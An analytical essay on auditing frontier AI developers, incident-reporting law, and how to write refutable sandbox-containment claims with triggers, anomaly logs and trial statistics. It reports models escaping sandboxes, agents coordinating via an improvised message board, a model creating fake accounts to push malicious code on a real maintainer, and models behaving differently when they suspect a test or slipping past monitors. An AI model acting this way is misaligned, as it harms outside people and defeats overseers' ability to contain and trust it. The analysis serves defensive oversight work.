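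Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1, since it covers selected tests of a few models. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what AAL-2 requires, but METR's autumn assessment addressed only one question, not the company's whole approach to risk.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits, so they have an interest in its adoption. That interest is a reason to take the proposed oversight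 body seriously.

### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence publicly pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But under such a pledge, the company still sets the terms.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an outside assessment, so a developer could comply by saying that it used no outside evaluators.

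The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it's doubtful whether the law obliged OpenAI to report it.

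SB 53 also protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing catastrophic risks if they report such a danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and pass them to their directors at least every quarter. METR's staff at Anthropic may have the same access as employees, but METR employs them, so it is unclear whether the law would protect them.

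The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. The code gives developers two days to make a first report if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The July break-in fits the cybersecurity category much better than it fits California's definition, although OpenAI might argue that the duty to report does not cover an internal test.

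The code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who take safety concerns to the authorities, and to remind staff every year how to do so. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

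### Objections to outside testers

Developers can fairly object that outsiders know less than their own staff. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case could not establish who would be using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) treats this lack of knowledge as a reason to embed outsiders within companies. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

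Even after six weeks or four months inside a developer, embedded evaluators will know less than its staff. But long familiarity can make staff too confident, as it did the German navy's Enigma experts. An evaluator only needs to know enough to ask for the right evidence and to notice when an answer is weak. Expertise still matters, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out. She wants evaluators to use tests that others can repeat, which would help readers who have no access to the developer.

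Access can also make evaluators dependent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, isn't properly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

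METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not simply defer to the company, and refusing payment removes one obvious pressure to do so. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in each of these reviews, so they don't show what it would do if it thought the company should stop a release, or how Anthropic would respond. Gyges is right about the comparison with banks, which cannot dismiss a government examiner whose findings they dislike. Rotating evaluators, or letting a third party assign them, would reduce their dependence on the company, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

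The remaining objection is that publication can help attackers and rivals. A report on how a model escaped its sandbox may teach someone else's model to do the same. Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and that in May others had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

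Developers and evaluators can handle much of this by delaying publication. OpenAI can ask for a delay, and Midnight Blue waited a year and a half before it went public about faults in police radios. Once the developer has repaired a fault, there is less reason to keep it secret. Commercial secrets are harder to handle because they may stay valuable for years. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions in the METR report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full version to directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

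### Who could stop a deployment

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The German army's codebreaking agency had that problem with the ciphers it tested in 1942.

Of the new arrangements, Transluce's has the clearest route to somebody with the power to act. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there without going through OpenAI's executives. The committee can halt a model's release under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, so the committee may be the only body outside OpenAI's management to receive them while a release can still be stopped,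 and if it did nothing, outsiders wouldn't know that it had been warned.

METR's findings about Anthropic become public, which puts pressure on the company but may come too late. METR's view that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. METR's team now works inside Anthropic and can raise a concern with the staff the same day, but Anthropic decides whether anyone has to respond before a release.

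At OpenAI, the September training guidelines let any one of several senior leaders stop a run, so an outside evaluator could get a run stopped by convincing just one of them. Goodfire's findings go to researchers who could take them to those leaders. But this only works if insiders agree with the evaluator and are willing to act against the company's commercial interest.

An unwelcome result could also go to a government. California's emergency office can receive a report, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law gives neither the power to order a model off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. The developer would not choose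 those experts or approve their report. They would probably know less about the company than METR's team does at Anthropic, at least at first, but the company could not end their access because it disliked their findings.

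## Writing containment claims that evidence can refute

OpenAI's safety case stated an assumption that one visit to a chatbot disproved, so in September 2026 the company could tell that the case had failed. It is harder to say what evidence would have refuted OpenAI's July description of a test environment as "highly isolated".

The wartime and later cases suggest seven requirements for a claim about containment:

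1. State what the claim covers and for how long. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether "the model" included its tools.
2. List the observations that would refute it. A German expert called Enigma secure as long as clerks handled the keys correctly, which left an excuse for any leak.
3. Write down what each innocent explanation predicts. If the British were reading naval Enigma with key lists from U-570, they should have lost it when the lists expired.
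4. Test the real system with real effort. German analysts studied Enigma without real German traffic.
5. Keep all anomalies in one log. The German army had the Polish decrypts, while the navy had the disturbed U-boat meetings.
6. Decide in advance which observations force a response, how quickly, and who outside the team makes the decision. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.
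7. Check that a repair would work under every explanation that is still possible. The German navy's emergency keyword made a stolen key list harder to use but did not stop codebreakers.

### Rewriting "the sandbox is secure"

Suppose a company tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes that can connect only to a store of approved software. Its safety case says "the sandbox is secure". A refutable version might read:

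> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, no model in our hacking tests will exchange data with another sandbox or any outside computer, except to download files from the approved store. This covers tests that partners build for us, and every model we have trained by 1 January, with all its tools and with its misuse safeguards off. Any of these events refutes the claim: the outer firewall records a connection to an address other than the approved store's; a model's output contains marker text that we keep only on outside computers; another organisation traces activity on its systems to one of our tests; or our red team gets a message out of a sandbox. If one of these occurs, or if the firewall's records stop for ten minutes, the duty security officer, who does not work for the testing team, will halt all the tests within 30 minutes.

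Most of these details come from past failures. The claim includes partners' tests because all four incidents that Anthropic found in its hacking tests happened in tests that a partner had built. It rules out contact between sandboxes because OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board. The company should keep the firewall's records on a machine that no model can reach, since the intruder at DigiNotar tampered with the logs. A gap in the records stops the tests because DigiNotar's daily check for false certificates was broken when DigiNotar needed it.

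The claim expires after three months because models change quickly. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may therefore work well on one model and miss a lot on the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

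A claim about connections is also easier to judge than a claim about harm, because people who disagree about what counts as severe harm can still agree that a firewall recorded a connection. DeepMind's safety case argued that its model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term. Barrett and colleagues found a definition in another DeepMind paper, which added that society, not the company, should decide whether a given harm was severe. Barrett and colleagues therefore had to choose their own threshold before they could review the safety case.

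A sandbox can work as intended while the model inside it writes a dangerous program that somebody later takes out and runs. The safety case needs other claims to cover that risk.

### What the innocent explanations predict

When the firewall records a forbidden connection, somebody will probably suggest a harmless reason for it. The team should write down in advance what it would expect to find in each case:

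| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The firewall's record is wrong | The computer at the other end has no record of the connection |
| An engineer was doing maintenance | There is a work order for that time, and the connection came from the engineer's account |
| The model made the connection | The model's transcript contains a matching command shortly before |

Staff could check most of these within an hour. If they find no work order, they should give up the maintenance explanation, however often it has been right before. They also need an estimate of how often harmless connections happen. The 21 disturbed U-boat meetings out of 48 could be strong evidence of a broken cipher or almost none, depending on how busy Allied patrols were.

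AISI did something similar with the explanation that a model attacked real people because it thought they were simulated. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case from its July hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm.

If the model had attacked only because it was mistaken about who was real, it should have held back whenever it understood that an attack would hurt somebody. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

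The question may have made the model notice something it had overlooked, so these experiments don't completely rule out an honest mistake. But a model that recognises the harm only when somebody asks is still unsafe to leave unsupervised. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model writes in its reasoning that everything is simulated.

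### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the company runs a model through 300 trials and the model never tries to leave the sandbox. If it has a probability *p* of trying in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01. If *p* were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance, so the record gives a 95 percent upper bound on *p* of about 1 percent.

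The true rate might be zero, but a rate of 1 percent would also fit the results fairly well. At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would include about 100 attempts. Companies run tests on this scale. Anthropic's search in July, for example, covered 141,006 test runs.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so the company would need about 30,000 clean trials to bring it down to one in 10,000.

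The trials must also be independent. If the company ran ten exercises 30 times each, and the model always behaved the same way in a given exercise, the company would have only ten independent results. The upper bound would then be about 26 percent. OpenAI's agents in July were even less independent, because they could pass discoveries to one another.

These trials measure how often a model tries to get out, but not whether it would succeed. To test that, the company needs people or models to try hard to escape, as in OpenAI's attacks on its own containment in the autumn.

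### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

On the most pessimistic reading, a clean trial in which the model had this thought is no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Only 12 of the 300 trials (4 percent) would then count. The chance of 12 clean trials is (1 − *p*)¹², which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.22, so the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 22 percent.

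Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs for AISI, or 21 percent. A model that misbehaved at that rate would still complete 12 runs without a failure about 6 percent of the time. If Anthropic had to discard 96 percent of its trials, it would need to run 7,500 to have 300 left.

The pessimistic reading is probably too harsh, because considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure the difference. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and another model judges whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

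| Which clean trials count | Number left | 95% upper bound | Possible failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 300 | 1% | 100 |
| Those in which awareness influenced no choice | 171 | 1.7% | 170 |
| Those in which the model never considered a test | 12 | 22% | 2,200 |

The two percentages come from different tests, not from this hypothetical set of 300, so the lower rows are only illustrations. They also assume that the remaining trials are typical. If the model considers that it may be in a test mainly when it sees a tempting way out, the 12 remaining trials are mostly ones where it saw none, and even 22 percent may be too low.

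It isn't clear whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. It may behave worse, since Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding that they were part of an exercise. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. One way to find out is to run the same scenario several times, varying how obvious it is that the scenario is a test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

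### Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

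This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

The overall rate can't settle this. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and breaks the rules in only 1.6 percent of those, but breaks them as often as Mythos 5 did in the rest. Its overall rate would be

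0.96 × 1.6% + 0.04 × 39% ≈ 3.1%,

which is exactly what Anthropic found. A model that had really improved, and broke the rules 3.1 percent of the time whatever it suspected, would get the same score.

The two explanations predict different results in the scenarios where the model suspects nothing, which would be about 40 in every 1,000. The model should break the rules in about 16 of those 40 if it behaves well only when it suspects a test, and in about one if it has really improved. Publishing that count would help a great deal, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

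The 3.1 percent also doesn't measure how strong a sandbox is, since Anthropic had weakened this one on purpose. AISI came closer to measuring this when it told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts got out without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

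Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better than earlier models at getting past a monitor when told to leave. A rate of 3.1 percent would still mean 310 cases in 10,000 runs. A company could not use these results to claim that the model will choose to stay in its sandbox, so its containment claim has to rest on the barrier and the monitor.

### One log of anomalies

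Anthropic admitted in September that its first search for breaches missed the oldest of its four incidents. Somebody might have noticed it much earlier if there had been a single log of which tests had internet access.

Each entry in such a log should record what somebody saw, how they explained it, what that explanation predicted, and whether anyone checked the prediction. Reviewers should look at the entries together. In Turing's example of the man who died in his bed, three facts that were inconclusive separately made heart failure very likely when combined.

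The log should also record the harm an event caused separately from what the event shows about the safeguard. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity, which may fairly describe the damage, but the event is strong evidence that the sandbox doesn't work.

For each entry, it would probably be enough for staff to note whether the event is about as likely if containment has failed as if it has held, several times as likely, or hundreds of times as likely. They don't need an exact likelihood ratio. Two of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to weigh its evidence formally, and found that doing so made them examine the evidence from different angles but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

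### Triggers

A trigger is an observation that requires a stated response under a rule fixed in advance. Without one, people can decide how bad a result must be after they have seen it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic on this point for how it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that this result did not cross the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have crossed it.

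OpenAI's rule from August is much closer to a proper trigger. Staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

Institutions also need a rule for restarting. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. About two months later, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI chose these conditions after the incident, so they were not a trigger, but committing to them publicly made it harder to settle for less when the pause became inconvenient.

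The decision-maker should lose nothing when the tests stop. Working for another department helps, but independence also depends on pay, access and the right to publish.

Fixed rules can go out of date. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the York researchers object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A company can revise its triggers too, as long as it records the reason and isn't responding to a trigger at the time.

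### Repairs

In August, Anthropic blamed its incidents on both a failure of operational security and faults in its models. Closing the open internet connection fixes only the security failure.

Better training might correct the model's faults, but nobody can yet be sure that it has. AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A company should also train its models to respect limits, even if it believes that its sandbox has no gaps.

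Before restarting, the team could list the explanations it has not ruled out and ask, for each one, whether the same thing could happen again after the repair if that explanation were true. If the German navy had done this in 1943, it would have had to answer yes for cryptanalysis.

### False alarms, cost and other objections

Strict triggers will cause false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would produce about 14 false alarms in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take seven hours of staff time, which is manageable. But Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and the same monitor would raise about 48,000 false alarms, enough to occupy a dozen people for a year.

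Anthropic handled the larger search in two stages. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, which Claude then reviewed. A company could handle live alerts the same way, pausing only the affected run while somebody checks, and stopping everything only when an observation refutes the containment claim. However, an automated reviewer can share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

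Pauses and thorough tests are expensive, and 30,000 trials of a long task may be impractical. But some of the most useful checks take little time or money. For example, trying to open an outside connection before each test takes seconds. It would be sensible to save the full procedure for frontier training and for tests with safeguards switched off.

A company can also narrow a claim until it is trivially true. The claim "No model will open an outside connection from a sandbox that we built ourselves" is refutable, but it may have been true at Anthropic all year. Reviewers can test a claim by asking whether each past incident would have refuted it. If several would not have, the claim is too narrow. Reviewers can also treat whatever the claim leaves out as a defeater for the whole safety case.

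Staff may also stop logging anomalies if an entry can halt an expensive run and make them unpopular. Automatic logging helps, but it misses some things that people notice. The company could measure underreporting by planting harmless anomalies. If it plants 20 and staff log 14, they are logging about 70 percent, so 35 real entries would suggest about 50 real anomalies. This estimate assumes that the planted anomalies are as easy to spot as the real ones. The company should also investigate any sudden drop in entries, since staff may have given up reporting.

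None of this determines how many failures a company should accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept as unsolved problems in the field. If a company states how many failures it will accept, others can at least criticise that number.

### What developers already do

Several developers meet parts of this list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out numbered claims, identifies the models it covers and discusses coverage dates. It also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

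OpenAI has gone furthest on testing and triggers, although the decision to stop a run is outside the team but not outside the developer.

Practice is weaker on explanations and logs. AISI and Anthropic both tested the simulation explanation carefully, but only after the incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in response to a breach, but a permanent log would have to reveal the next breach while it was still happening.

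In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee it. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements. For now, a developer can still write "the sandbox is secure" without elaborating.
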